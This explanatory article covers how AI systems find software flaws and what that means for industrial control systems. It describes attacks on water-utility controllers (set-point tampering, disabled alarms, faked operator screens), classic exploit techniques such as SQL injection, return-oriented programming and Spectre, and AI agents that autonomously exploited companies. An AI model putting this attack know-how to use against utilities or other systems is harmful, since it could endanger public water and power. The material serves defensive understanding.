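# AI discovery of new cyberattack methods and the risk to industrial control systems and critical infrastructure

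## What are industrial control systems, and how can an attack on them cause physical harm?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of controllers, sensors, networks and operator stations that run an industrial process, such as treating drinking water, generating electricity or assembling cars. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Information technology (IT), by contrast, handles data such as email, payroll and customer records. Power grids, waterworks, pipelines, railways and factories all depend on OT, and an attack on it, unlike one on a payroll system, can flood a street or cut the pressure in a town's pipes.

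The 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how industrial control systems started out isolated, with proprietary protocols and specialized hardware, and later adopted ordinary computers, operating systems and network connections. Managers wanted production figures in the office, and engineers wanted to fix faults without driving to the site. Intruders can use the same connections to get in. AI systems have become good at finding previously unknown software flaws, and most routes into a plant now involve software. It is harder to judge how much this matters for the pumps and breakers themselves, because an attacker who exploits a software flaw still has much to do before a machine breaks.

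### A water tank and its controller

An imaginary town has a water tank on a hill. The tank is 6 meters deep, and gravity carries water from it to the houses. A pump at the foot of the hill refills it. A sensor in the tank measures the depth of the water and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer in a cabinet near the pump. The town's engineer has programmed the PLC to start the pump when the depth falls to 2 meters, stop it at 5 meters, and raise an alarm at 5.3 meters.

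The PLC runs that program repeatedly, reading the sensor, comparing the reading with the stored numbers (called set points) and switching the pump on or off. The pump changes the depth, and the sensor measures the new depth in the next cycle. This is a control loop, and it runs without a person operating it. A large plant has many of these loops, some nested inside others, with cycle times that NIST says range from milliseconds to minutes.

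An operator monitors the site from an office across town. Her screen, called a human-machine interface, shows the water depth, the state of the pump and any alarms. She can use it to change a set point or to start and stop the pump herself. A town might have thirty such sites, and the software that collects their readings and sends commands back over radio or cellular links is called a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Because the operator can't see the water, she has to trust a reading that has passed through a sensor, a PLC, a radio link and a server.

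### Stopping the controller, altering it, or faking the screen

Suppose the pump raises the level by 0.6 meters an hour when it is running, and the town's use lowers the level by 0.3 meters an hour when the pump is off. The depth is 3 meters and the pump is running when an intruder becomes able to send commands to the PLC.

The crudest attack is to stop the controller. If the pump is wired to shut off when that happens, the tank is empty in ten hours. If it is wired to stay in its last state and was running, the water reaches the rim in five. Either way, the operator has a good chance of noticing because her readings have frozen or vanished, and someone can drive out and work the pump by hand.

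Something close to this happened to American water utilities in the summer of 2026. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint warning from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, describes how intruders reached PLCs connected directly to the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords. Utilities could no longer monitor the equipment and in some cases could no longer use it. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents within days, and the effects included lost pressure and flooding. When pipes lose pressure, untreated groundwater can seep in, so an attack can threaten people's health even if every pump and valve still works. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) reported boil-water notices and sustained manual operation.

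Altering the settings is harder to notice. The intruder raises the stop level from 5 meters to 7, which is higher than the 6-meter tank, and raises the alarm level with it. The PLC and the pump keep running, and five hours later the tank overflows without an alarm. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued by the FBI and six other agencies, describes a real case of the same type. At one American site, the intruders loaded a new project file (the file that holds a controller's logic and settings) onto a PLC. The new file kept the logic that downstream equipment needed, but added logic that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that had disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without the operator being warned.

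Faking the screen doesn't affect the water directly, because the PLC takes its reading from the sensor, but it can mislead the operator. She may start the pump on a full tank if the screen falsely shows 1.5 meters, and she will leave the tank alone if the screen shows a steady 4 meters while the altered set point is making it overflow. Stuxnet, the worm that was discovered in 2010 after damaging equipment in Iran's nuclear program, was so hard for the plant's staff to notice because it combined altered control with false readings.

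The closest real case to the imaginary tank is in Muleshoe, Texas, where a tank overflowed after a hack in January 2024. Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *Russia-linked hacking group suspected of carrying out cyberattack on Texas water facility*, that the security firm Mandiant suspected a group with ties to the Russian government. The tank overflowed for about 30 to 45 minutes, according to The Dallas Express, before staff disconnected the system and switched to manual operation.

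### The layers between an office and a pump

In the 2026 water attacks, intruders could reach the controllers from the open internet. CISA pointed out that some of the connections were cellular modems that a vendor or installer had fitted and the utility may never have documented. A better-built plant puts several networks between the internet and its controllers. Engineers usually describe these networks with the Purdue model, a scheme of numbered levels that runs from the business network down to the machinery. The names below follow OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes.

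| Level | What sits there | In the water tank example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, billing, internet access | Computers at the town hall |
| 3.5: demilitarized zone | Servers that pass data between office and plant | A copy of the day's pumping figures |
| 3: site operations | Plant-wide servers and engineering computers | The machine on which the engineer writes the PLC's program |
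| 2: supervisory control | Operator screens, SCADA software | The operator's screen |
| 1: basic control | PLCs and other controllers | The PLC by the pump |
| 0: physical process | Sensors and actuators, the devices that move or switch something | The level sensor and the pump |

The network equipment maker Cisco describes the demilitarized zone (DMZ) as a buffer where the office and the plant can share data and services. When town hall staff need yesterday's pumping figures, a plant server copies them to a machine in the DMZ and the staff read them there, so no office computer ever connects to the control network. Firewalls on both sides of the DMZ enforce this by blocking traffic that isn't allowed to cross. NIST recommends rules that allow connections only between neighboring levels, which would force an intruder at the town hall to take over one machine after another on the way down.

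Some plants replace a firewall with a unidirectional gateway, which lets data travel only one way. If the gateway points outward, pumping figures can leave but no commands can come in. The engineer can then no longer adjust the PLC from home. Many sites want that convenience, so they instead install a remote access gateway, a machine that checks who is connecting before it lets them through. These gateways are exposed to the outside world and run ordinary software with ordinary flaws, so they are an obvious target for an attacker who has a newly found software flaw.

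The SANS Institute, a security training organization, observes in *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures* that devices at the lower levels have more access to critical processes but fewer security features of their own, so they rely on the layers above for protection. It adds that the Purdue model was not originally conceived as a security model. A plant can match the diagram and still have a forgotten modem at level 1. Firewalls between levels also don't stop movement within a level, so an intruder who takes over one machine in a zone can often reach the others in that zone freely.

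### Safety systems and mechanical protection

A float switch can prevent a flood even after an intruder has raised the stop level to 7 meters. Suppose the switch hangs in the tank at 5.6 meters, with its own wire to the pump's power supply. After four hours and twenty minutes, the water lifts the float, and the switch cuts the power and stops the pump. The PLC plays no part in this, and no message over the network can prevent it.

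Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities have a far more elaborate version, called a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, controller, and valves or switches, and its only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from everything else. NIST notes that some newer designs let the safety system and the ordinary control system communicate, or combine the two in one device. This gives operators more information, but it can also give an intruder who holds the control system a path to the safety system. For that reason, *Damage to Property* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalog of attackers' techniques, recommends keeping safety systems on their own network.

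The same entry recommends protective devices with as few digital parts as possible: interlocks, release valves, and rupture disks, which are thin plates that burst at a known pressure. The tank's overflow pipe is another such device, and it can't be hacked because it has no digital parts.

Each of these protections guards only against a hazard that an engineer anticipated. The float switch prevents overfilling, but it does nothing for a town whose tank is draining because the pump has stopped, since a stopped pump is safe for the equipment. Safety systems generally work by shutting things down, so they may not hinder an attacker who only wants a shutdown.

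### Why plants do not run their computers as offices do

A refinery cannot restart a misbehaving controller as readily as an office worker restarts a computer, because the process it runs may take days to stop and restart, and a pause at the wrong moment can ruin the product or endanger people. NIST gives a typical lifetime of three to five years for IT components and 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, for OT. Plants schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the plant have to test a software update before the plant installs it, so known flaws stay unpatched far longer than they would in an office. Some sites run operating systems that no longer receive fixes.

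OT also has different security priorities. A bank worries most about someone reading or altering its data. In OT, human safety comes first, then keeping the process correct and available. Secrecy comes last, because information such as the water level in a town's tank is hardly worth stealing. These priorities change which precautions make sense. Locking an account after three wrong passwords is good practice in an office, but it could be disastrous in a control room, where an operator under stress in an emergency may mistype the password and be locked out.

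The most important difference for an attacker is in the protocols, the formats in which industrial devices exchange messages. Many were designed when only employees in the building could use the control network, and they have no authentication, meaning they don't check who sent a message. If a PLC receives a correctly formed command to set the stop level to 7 meters, it carries it out, whether the command came from the operator's station or a stranger's laptop on the same network. In guidance that MeriTalk quotes, CISA warns that attackers can impersonate a device or change a message in transit, and adds that secure versions of these protocols have existed for more than two decades.

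Few plants have adopted secure versions of industrial protocols. CISA asked operators in five sectors why, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarizes their answers. Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally. Operators also feared delay, with some reason. One standard for electrical equipment allows certain protective messages 3 milliseconds from end to end, and an old device may not be able to check a digital signature in that time. They also worried that an expired security certificate would cause a device to discard a critical safety message. Many were reluctant partly because they mistakenly assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything. Signing a message proves where it came from without hiding its contents, and would let a device reject commands from a stranger's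 laptop.

A PLC without this kind of check is working as its makers intended, so an ordinary patch that repairs a coding error will not add the check. An intruder who has reached the control network may therefore not need a software flaw to command the pump. The FBI and its partners found the Iranian-affiliated group connecting to misconfigured PLCs with the manufacturers' own programming software, which the plant's engineers also use.

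### Access, disruption and destruction

News reports tend to call a plant "hacked" whatever the result, but the results vary widely. *Access to a controller* means that the intruder can read data from it or send it commands. In the example, the intruder can see the set points and could change them, but has not yet affected the town's water supply. *Disruption of a service* means that the process stops or runs badly until people fix it. The tank overflows or the taps run dry, and staff have to go to the pump and run it by hand. *Destruction of equipment* means that something breaks, such as the pump motor burning out, and has to be repaired or replaced even if staff regain control of the system.

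MITRE ATT&CK distinguishes temporary from lasting disruption. It calls a temporary inability to command the process "denial of control" and one that continues after the interference has ended "loss of control". The matching terms for operators' ability to monitor the process are "denial of view" and "loss of view". The distinction matters for recovery because a denial may end by itself, while a loss can require a technician at every site.

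Moving from access to disruption can be easy. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S. Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts at least 12 states and 100 municipalities affected in the summer of 2026. It attributes the attackers' success to default passwords, missing authentication and equipment connected to the internet, and credits manual overrides and backup water with preventing severe effects such as flooding. This somewhat overstates how well those safeguards worked, since the FBI and EPA received reports of flooding. But they also found that the harm at each utility depended on what its PLC did and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

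Destroying equipment on purpose takes more knowledge than disrupting a process. An intruder can make the tank overflow by changing a number or two. To wreck the pump, the intruder has to know what it cannot withstand, which protective devices would activate, and how soon a person would arrive. This is process knowledge, an understanding of the physical process as distinct from the computers that run it. Crude meddling also breaks equipment sometimes. CISA and partner agencies reported in December 2025 that pro-Russian hacktivists had got into control devices through poorly secured remote-screen connections, with effects that included physical damage. But an intruder very probably needs expertise to choose in advance what to destroy and then succeed in destroying it.

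The three levels do not rank attacks by how much people suffer. At Maroochy in Australia, an intruder interfered with pumping stations and spilled 800,000 liters of raw sewage into parks and rivers. This counts as disruption, but it was considerably worse for people than a burned-out motor. Disruption can also spread. NIST describes a scenario in which a power company loses the radio links to its SCADA equipment, which takes a large generator offline, and the resulting imbalance causes a blackout that reaches refineries, pipelines and water treatment works.

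### Flaws, exploits and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Examples include a default password on the town's modem and a programming error in the remote access gateway that lets a stranger past the login page. If nobody who could fix a flaw knows about it, no patch exists, and the flaw is called a zero-day because the maker has had zero days to respond.

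An exploit is a working method or program that makes use of a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability does not automatically produce an exploit, because many programming errors merely crash the program, and turning a crash into control over the machine can take much longer than finding the error. An attack chain is a sequence of steps, each of which makes the next possible. An intruder attacking the town might steal a clerk's password, use it to reach the gateway, exploit the flaw there, take over the engineer's computer and use it to send the PLC a new stop level. Only one of those steps uses a software flaw. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists five ways attackers cause OT incidents: vulnerable software or firmware, weak authentication, poor separation between networks, insecure protocols and insecure remote access.

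An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by using tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. The model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output, stores notes from earlier steps and applies any limits the developers have set. The model uses the output to write its next command, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of budget.

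Researchers often state that budget in tokens, the small pieces of text, typically a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. AI companies charge by the token, so a token count also roughly indicates cost. An agent with ten times the tokens can try more approaches and recover from more dead ends. The same model can also do much better in one harness than in another. A test result for an AI attacker therefore depends on the model, the harness and the budget.

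## What counts as a new attack method?

When an AI system is reported to have "discovered a new attack", it has usually found a familiar kind of programming mistake in a program nobody had checked closely enough. Much more rarely, it has found a way for software or hardware to fail that no designer had considered. A patch fixes a familiar mistake, but an unfamiliar kind of failure can leave a whole industry without a defense for a while. The five levels below separate these cases, using tests that anyone with the details of a finding can apply.

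| Level | Test | In the imaginary town |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A known flaw adapted to another product | A public record describes the same mistake elsewhere, and the same repair works | The remote access gateway contains code copied from a product with a published login flaw |
| 2. A new flaw of a known class | No record describes this flaw, but the standard advice for its class would have prevented it | The gateway's programmers let input run past the end of a memory buffer |
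| 3. A new chain of known weaknesses | Every step has a published match, but the sequence does not | A server in the buffer zone holds an old password that also opens the engineer's computer |
| 4. A new technique for a known goal | It works on unrelated products and gets past a defense that stopped earlier techniques | An intruder takes over the gateway despite a memory protection designed to prevent that |
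| 5. A new vulnerability class | It breaks an assumption that designers everywhere relied on, and unrelated products turn out to have the flaw | Correctly written gateway software leaks passwords because of how its processor works |

Breaking into a product through a flaw already published for that same product doesn't reach level 1, however much damage it does.

Many of the AI discoveries in the news belong at level 2. Researchers writing for the technology site TechInformed described an automated system that used language models to find and exploit a flaw in a WordPress plugin with more than 300,000 users. The flaw allowed SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from 1998. Another researcher had found the same flaw independently. Criminals have reached this level too. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes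 an exploit that let someone with a valid password skip the second login check on a popular administration tool. Google's researchers suspected AI because the script contained textbook-style notes and an invented severity score. The flaw was a misplaced trust assumption that contradicted the program's own login rules. A tool that looks for crashes would probably miss it, but login mistakes are a very old type of flaw.

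At level 3, each part of the attack is unremarkable on its own. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalog of the mistakes that cause vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a chain as a sequence in which one weakness creates the conditions for the next. An attack chain is broader, since it can also include a stolen password or a forgotten modem. Finding one takes more persistence than insight. SC Media's commentary *Why human-speed defense has failed* describes an OpenAI test agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face after more than 17,000 actions, most of which led nowhere.

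### Three human discoveries

*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, a 1998 article by Jeff Forristal (writing as rain.forest.puppy) in the hacker magazine Phrack, was probably the first public account of SQL injection. Forristal later told eSecurity Planet that he came across the problem while writing about how to hack a Windows server, when few websites had a full database behind them.

Programs use the SQL language to query databases. A website that looks up a customer's order may build its query by joining its own text to whatever the customer typed. If the customer types characters that have a meaning in SQL, the database can run part of the input as a command. Firewalls did not stop the attack because it arrived as an ordinary web request, and the database accepted the query because it came from the website's own server. Many products made the same mistake of mixing data and commands in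 one piece of text. Forristal followed up with *How I hacked PacketStorm* (2000), an advisory about a program for running web forums.

Return-oriented programming gets around a specific defense against buffer overflows. In a classic buffer overflow, an attacker sends more data than a memory buffer can hold, puts instructions in the excess and makes the program run them. System makers responded by making each region of memory writable or runnable but never both, so that planted instructions wouldn't run. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to plant instructions. Ordinary programs contain many short instruction sequences that end in a "return", which makes the processor fetch its next address from a list in memory. An attacker who can overwrite that list can string these sequences together into a new program. The memory restriction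 doesn't stop this, because every instruction that runs was already there.

Strictly speaking, this is level 4, because the attacker still needs a memory flaw of a known class to get started. Attackers had already been chaining whole library functions for years, but Shacham showed that they could perform any computation using fragments alone. *Return-Oriented Programming*, the fuller paper that superseded his, extended the result to a second, very different processor design. For defenders, the effect was close to that of a new class, because a protection they relied on in many products turned out to stop only one way of taking over a program.

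Spectre is the clearest example of level 5. When a program reaches a decision that depends on data still on its way from memory, a modern processor guesses the outcome and carries on, then undoes the work if the guess was wrong. Designers had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) showed in *Spectre Attacks* that data fetched during a wrong guess stays in the cache, a small fast memory, even after the work is undone, and that reading it again is measurably quicker.

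Suppose a program checks that a request is within bounds before it reads memory. The attacker sends valid requests until the processor predicts that the check will pass, and then sends an invalid one. Before the check finishes, the processor reads a secret byte and uses it to choose a second location to fetch. It then detects the wrong prediction and discards the results, but the data from the second location is still in the cache. The attacker times reads of the possible locations and works out the byte from which one is fast.

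The victim program in this example has no bug in the usual sense, so an ordinary code review would have found nothing to fix. The isolation between programs, and between a web page and the browser showing it, depended on the processor leaving no trace of work it discarded. Kocher and colleagues confirmed the attack on Intel, AMD and ARM-based chips and concluded that a sound solution would require changes to processor designs. A patch already widely used against Meltdown, a related flaw, did not protect against Spectre. Five years later, *Penetrating Shields* (2023) cited many variants of both.

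But most of the techniques behind Spectre were old. Researchers had been leaking secrets through cache timing for years, and one version of the attack borrows from return-oriented programming. Google's Project Zero had also independently reached some of the same results. The new part was recognizing that these techniques could be combined to break an assumption nobody had questioned. If new attacks are typically found this way, AI systems may be closer to level 5 than it sounds, because they are good at recombining what they have read.

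### Judging whether a finding is new

The obvious way to check whether an attack method is new is to look for earlier work. Version 5.0 of the CWE catalog contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), and a close match there is good evidence against level 5. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence for level 5, because the catalog can lag by years. MITRE's *News & Events* (2024) mentions four new entries for Spectre-type leaks, six years after the Spectre paper. New entries are also not always new discoveries. One of the 16 weaknesses added in version 5.0 covers chip designs that behave differently in simulation than in the finished hardware, and a working group wrote it to fill a known gap.

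Another problem is that no attack method is new if it is described broadly enough. Spectre and a password left on a public web page are both an "exposure of sensitive information". A level 5 claim should be compared with entries specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent the mistake. MITRE calls these entries "base weaknesses" and, confusingly, uses "class" for broader ones.

An expert can search more deeply than a catalog allows. James Kettle is director of research at PortSwigger, which sells tools for testing websites, and he has spent four years on an attack called HTTP desync. Many websites pass different visitors' requests to an inner server over one shared connection. If the outer and inner servers disagree about where one request ends, an attacker can tamper with a stranger's request. In *Can AI do novel security research?*, Kettle (2026) describes an AI system he built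 to invent new ways of causing this disagreement. He chose the topic partly because he would recognize an old idea. He needed that knowledge, because when he simply asked for novel techniques, many of the results looked as if they came straight from his own past research. The best were still unoriginal, but obscure enough that a newcomer could have mistaken them for new.

Any claim that an AI invented an attack is hard to prove, because a language model's training data includes a great deal of published security research and the model may be recalling an attack from it. Kettle avoided this problem by testing models on a technique he had invented but never published. It detects whether a website's outer server alters text in transit by using the inner server's length limit to measure the text. The best OpenAI and Anthropic models available at the time never came up with the technique when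 he asked the general question. After he narrowed the question and ruled out one unhelpful answer, they succeeded 5% of the time. When he added a related technique as inspiration, the rate fell back to zero because the models focused on the wrong aspect of it. When he repeated the test with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same inspiration raised the rate to 30%.

That is evidence that models can come up with an idea they have not read, but it covers only one technique, and Kettle already knew the answer when he narrowed the question. Repeating the test on future models would be unreliable because their training data may include his paper.

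Another approach is to test models on systems where nobody has planned an attack for them to find. In many hacking exercises, the designers hide a flaw and know how to reach it, so a success may show only that the model can retrace a human plan. FrontierCyber, a test by the AI security company Irregular, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no set path. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium and 39% on hard, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier. These scores are good evidence that a model can find an attack without following a human plan, but they don't measure how new the attacks were, since some challenges allow the model to exploit a known flaw. The model may also have seen the idea in training.

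### A candidate for level 5

Kettle's system, the HTTP Terminator, split 138 technical specifications into 15,000 fragments and fed them to a model one at a time as inspiration. This produced 30,000 candidate techniques, which the system tried on websites whose owners had authorized testing. About 700 targets were vulnerable. One technique worked on several server products and exposed more than 200 sites. It belongs at level 4 because it reached a familiar goal in a new way that didn't depend on one maker's mistake.

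One of these results led to an idea that may go further. The AI suggested that servers were using the same code to read incoming requests and outgoing responses. If so, an attacker could use a request to target features meant only for responses. Kettle named this Shared-Parser Confusion, and PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) presents it as a new class of vulnerability. The closest earlier work Kettle found was by the researcher Orange Tsai, who had exploited something similar in the Apache web server but had not extended it to other servers.

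The case for level 5 is reasonable because the idea applies across products and explains odd behavior that Kettle had seen before. But Kettle is judging the novelty of a discovery he helped make, and his employer, PortSwigger, sells an AI testing product that Hughes (2026) connects to the research in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* The claim will be much stronger if outsiders find flaws of this kind in unrelated software. The AI also deserves only part of the credit. It made the connection only intermittently, and Kettle recognized that the connection was important and checked it. He believes that neither of them would have made the discovery alone.

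### Does novelty make an attack more harmful?

A new class of attack can defeat many defenses at once if those defenses share an assumption. Until someone describes the class, operators may not know what to watch for. If only a new processor can fully fix the flaw, as with Spectre, a plant could remain exposed until it next replaces its equipment.

Intruders seldom seem to need new attack methods. Default passwords and exposed controllers were enough for the attacks on American water utilities in 2026. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a novice who gave AI coding agents lists of addresses and vague instructions. The agents looked up publicly documented flaws and wrote the exploits. He got into at least 14 companies without discovering anything new, though there is no sign that he made any money.

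SQL injection did much of its harm long after it stopped being new. In 2009 Tom Cross of IBM told eWeek that criminals had learned to use it broadly only in the previous year or so, a decade after Forristal's article. The Pwnie Awards, a set of security prizes, credited Forristal in a year when automated attacks had reportedly compromised more than half a million websites. In 2025 SQL injection still ranked second among MITRE's most dangerous software weaknesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

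A flaw's reach is probably a better guide to harm than its level. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World*, reports that a researcher at the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical memory-corruption flaw in Java, which about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. Finding the flaw took an hour, writing an exploit took two more, and the AI cost less than $200 in total. Memory corruption is a decades-old class of flaw, so this one is level 2. A model could likewise cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability by producing zero-day exploits for many well-defended systems, even if every exploit belonged to a known class.

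The ten-year delay with SQL injection is only partly reassuring, because it came from the time criminals needed to hear about the technique, understand it and build tools for it. SlashGear's novice skipped most of that work for the flaws he used. If agents can do the same with a newly published class of flaw, defenders will have far less time to adapt than websites had after 1998.

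## How do AI systems find unknown software flaws?

Most AI systems that look for software flaws work roughly like a human code reviewer. They read a program, guess where it might go wrong, and run a test to find out. Many of the guesses are wrong, so a system's usefulness depends on how well it checks them.

### From suspicious code to a confirmed flaw

Suppose each message to the imaginary town's remote access gateway begins with the length of the rest of the message. The gateway copies the rest into a 256-byte memory buffer, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the length fits. If the rest is 300 bytes long, the last 44 bytes overwrite whatever is next to the buffer in memory.

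An AI system has to find this piece of code in a large program, but a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. *The Augmented Auditor*, a talk by two testers at the security firm Synacktiv (Tellier and Vincent, 2026), puts the limit at about 3.5 megabytes of raw code for a model that can take in a million tokens. The testers use a conventional scanner to mark suspicious paths through the program and have the model read only those. *Revelio* describes a system that instead gives every file to its own sub-agent, collects a long list of guesses, and weeds out the bad ones later, which is practical now that tokens are cheap enough. Using a scanner first saves money, but the model never sees code the scanner didn't mark.

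The agent next checks whether an attacker's input can reach the suspicious code by tracing the program's calls back from the suspect line to the places where outside data comes in. The missing length check is harmless if an earlier part of the gateway already rejects messages over 256 bytes, and much less serious if only logged-in users can send such a message. Models often misjudge what an attacker would need. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a flaw in the program Temporal Server that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview rated critical. The program's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

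The agent then needs a hypothesis specific enough to test, such as "a 300-byte message overwrites 44 bytes of neighboring memory" rather than "the gateway handles input carelessly." It writes a small program that sends such a message to a copy of the gateway in an isolated environment. The copy usually runs with a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. This helps because a small overflow may cause no visible trouble.

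Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this loop running on more than fifty of the internet company's code repositories. When a program didn't behave as predicted, Mythos Preview read the failure, adjusted the hypothesis and tried again. Other models found many of the same bugs in the same harness but tended to stop after writing a thoughtful description, without establishing whether anyone could exploit the bug.

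A failed test does not prove that the code is sound. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a flaw in a widely used media framework that stayed hidden at first because the test machine had too little memory to trigger it, and a person had to help. Tests can also produce false positives, when an agent breaks a test copy that it has set up unlike any real installation. In a later post, Cloudflare recommends using one model for discovery and a different one for validation, since a single model tends to analyze code the same way each time.

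Removing duplicate reports is also necessary. Three sub-agents may each report the gateway's missing length check because they reached it through different types of message, even though one repair would fix it.

Finally, a person checks the remaining candidates, and this step creates a backlog. Mythos Preview's search of open-source projects produced 23,019 candidate flaws, according to Help Net Security. By May 22, 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Echo, a software security company that compiled the figures, doubts that the 1,900 were a random sample. If Anthropic sent out the most convincing candidates first, the confirmation rate for the other 21,119 could be considerably lower. The review also lowered severity ratings. Of 27 published flaws with entries in the public CVE register, Mythos had rated eight critical, and only one of those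 ratings held.

*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that sends unreviewed AI bug reports to open-source projects that ask for them. The projects' maintainers then have to check the reports themselves.

### Fuzzers and rule-based scanners

Programmers had automated ways of finding flaws long before language models. One is fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see if any make it crash. A fuzzer for the gateway would take a valid message, change a few bits, send it, and repeat this for days. Better fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means they record which parts of the program each input ran and keep any input that reached a new part as a starting point for further changes. Fuzzing works without any understanding of the program, and a crash is strong evidence of a flaw.

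But a fuzzer depends on luck. Suppose the gateway copies data only from messages that begin with a certain four-byte value. A random value will match about once in 4.3 billion tries. Engineers get around simple cases by giving the fuzzer valid messages to start from, but an input in which several fields must agree and one must be wrong is much harder to hit by chance. A model that reads the source code can find the four-byte value and put it in its first test message.

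A fuzzer can also run a faulty line without triggering the flaw. TechSpot's *Anthropic unveils new powerful AI that finds software flaws* reports that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a video library, in a line that automated tests had run five million times. The line presumably fails only for an unusual combination of values.

A rule-based scanner examines a program's code without running it. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, turns source code into a database that an auditor can search with queries. Tellier and Vincent show that a text search for a function that launches other programs also returns every comment and log message that mentions the function, while a CodeQL query returns only the real calls. The scanner can also follow data from where it enters a program to where it could do harm, and it gives the same answer every time. However, someone has to list the dangerous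 functions in each language and library, and a query may return hundreds of paths that a person must check by hand. *OpenAnt* (2026), which presents an open-source system that combines program analysis with a language model, also criticizes scanners for false alarms. It adds that fuzzing takes a lot of setup and often targets only narrow types of bugs.

A language model can use information that neither kind of tool can interpret. For example, it may detect that a comment restricts a function to administrators but the code doesn't enforce the restriction. It may also miss the same mismatch on the next run, or report one that doesn't exist, so combining the methods makes sense. SC Media's *7 vulnerabilities found in widely used FatFs library* reports that the security firm runZero used AI-powered fuzzing to find seven flaws in FatFs, a library for reading USB drives and memory cards. Some industrial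 controllers contain this library, and an attacker could reach the flaws with a malformed USB drive or firmware update file.

### From contest programs to Mythos

In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which programs built by seven teams hacked one another without human help, according to Cloudflare. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, asked teams to build systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software.

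In *Project Naptime*, Glazunov and Brand (2024) explored whether language models had come to understand code well enough to help Google's Project Zero team, which still did much of its work by reading code manually. Naptime grew into an agent called Big Sleep. It found its first real-world zero-day in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

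AI systems can find flaws even in software that experts have tested heavily. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the startup AISLE, whose system found all twelve new flaws announced in OpenSSL's security release of January 27, 2026. OpenSSL encrypts a large share of internet traffic. Three of the flaws had entered the code between 1998 and 2000 and remained there, although researchers had fuzzed OpenSSL for millions of processor hours and teams including Google's had audited it. One of the twelve was a buffer overflow that an attacker might be able to exploit remotely. AISLE was describing its own product, so its account of how little help the system needed deserves some caution. The flaws themselves are not in doubt, since OpenSSL announced them and accepted the system's proposed patches for five of them.

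Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. Besides the FFmpeg bug, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser. According to HotHardware, that is more than ten times as many as a comparable scan with an earlier Claude model found.

These totals don't reliably show how much better the model had become. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits to the organizations with early access, so the surge in reported flaws could reflect more searching. Epoch AI also looked at curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already tried several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch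 AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits, which also helps weed out false alarms. That conclusion seems right for the kinds of flaws those scanners could find, but later tests show large differences between models on flaws that depend on a program's purpose.

Widely available models have improved too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* covers tests of 50 models by Forescout, a company that sells security for connected devices. In 2025, 55% of the models Forescout tried failed basic vulnerability research tasks, but in 2026 all of them completed the tasks. Forescout also used AI to find four zero-days in the program OpenNDS, including one that its own staff had missed when they analyzed the code by hand.

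### Forescout's study of ten TCP/IP stacks

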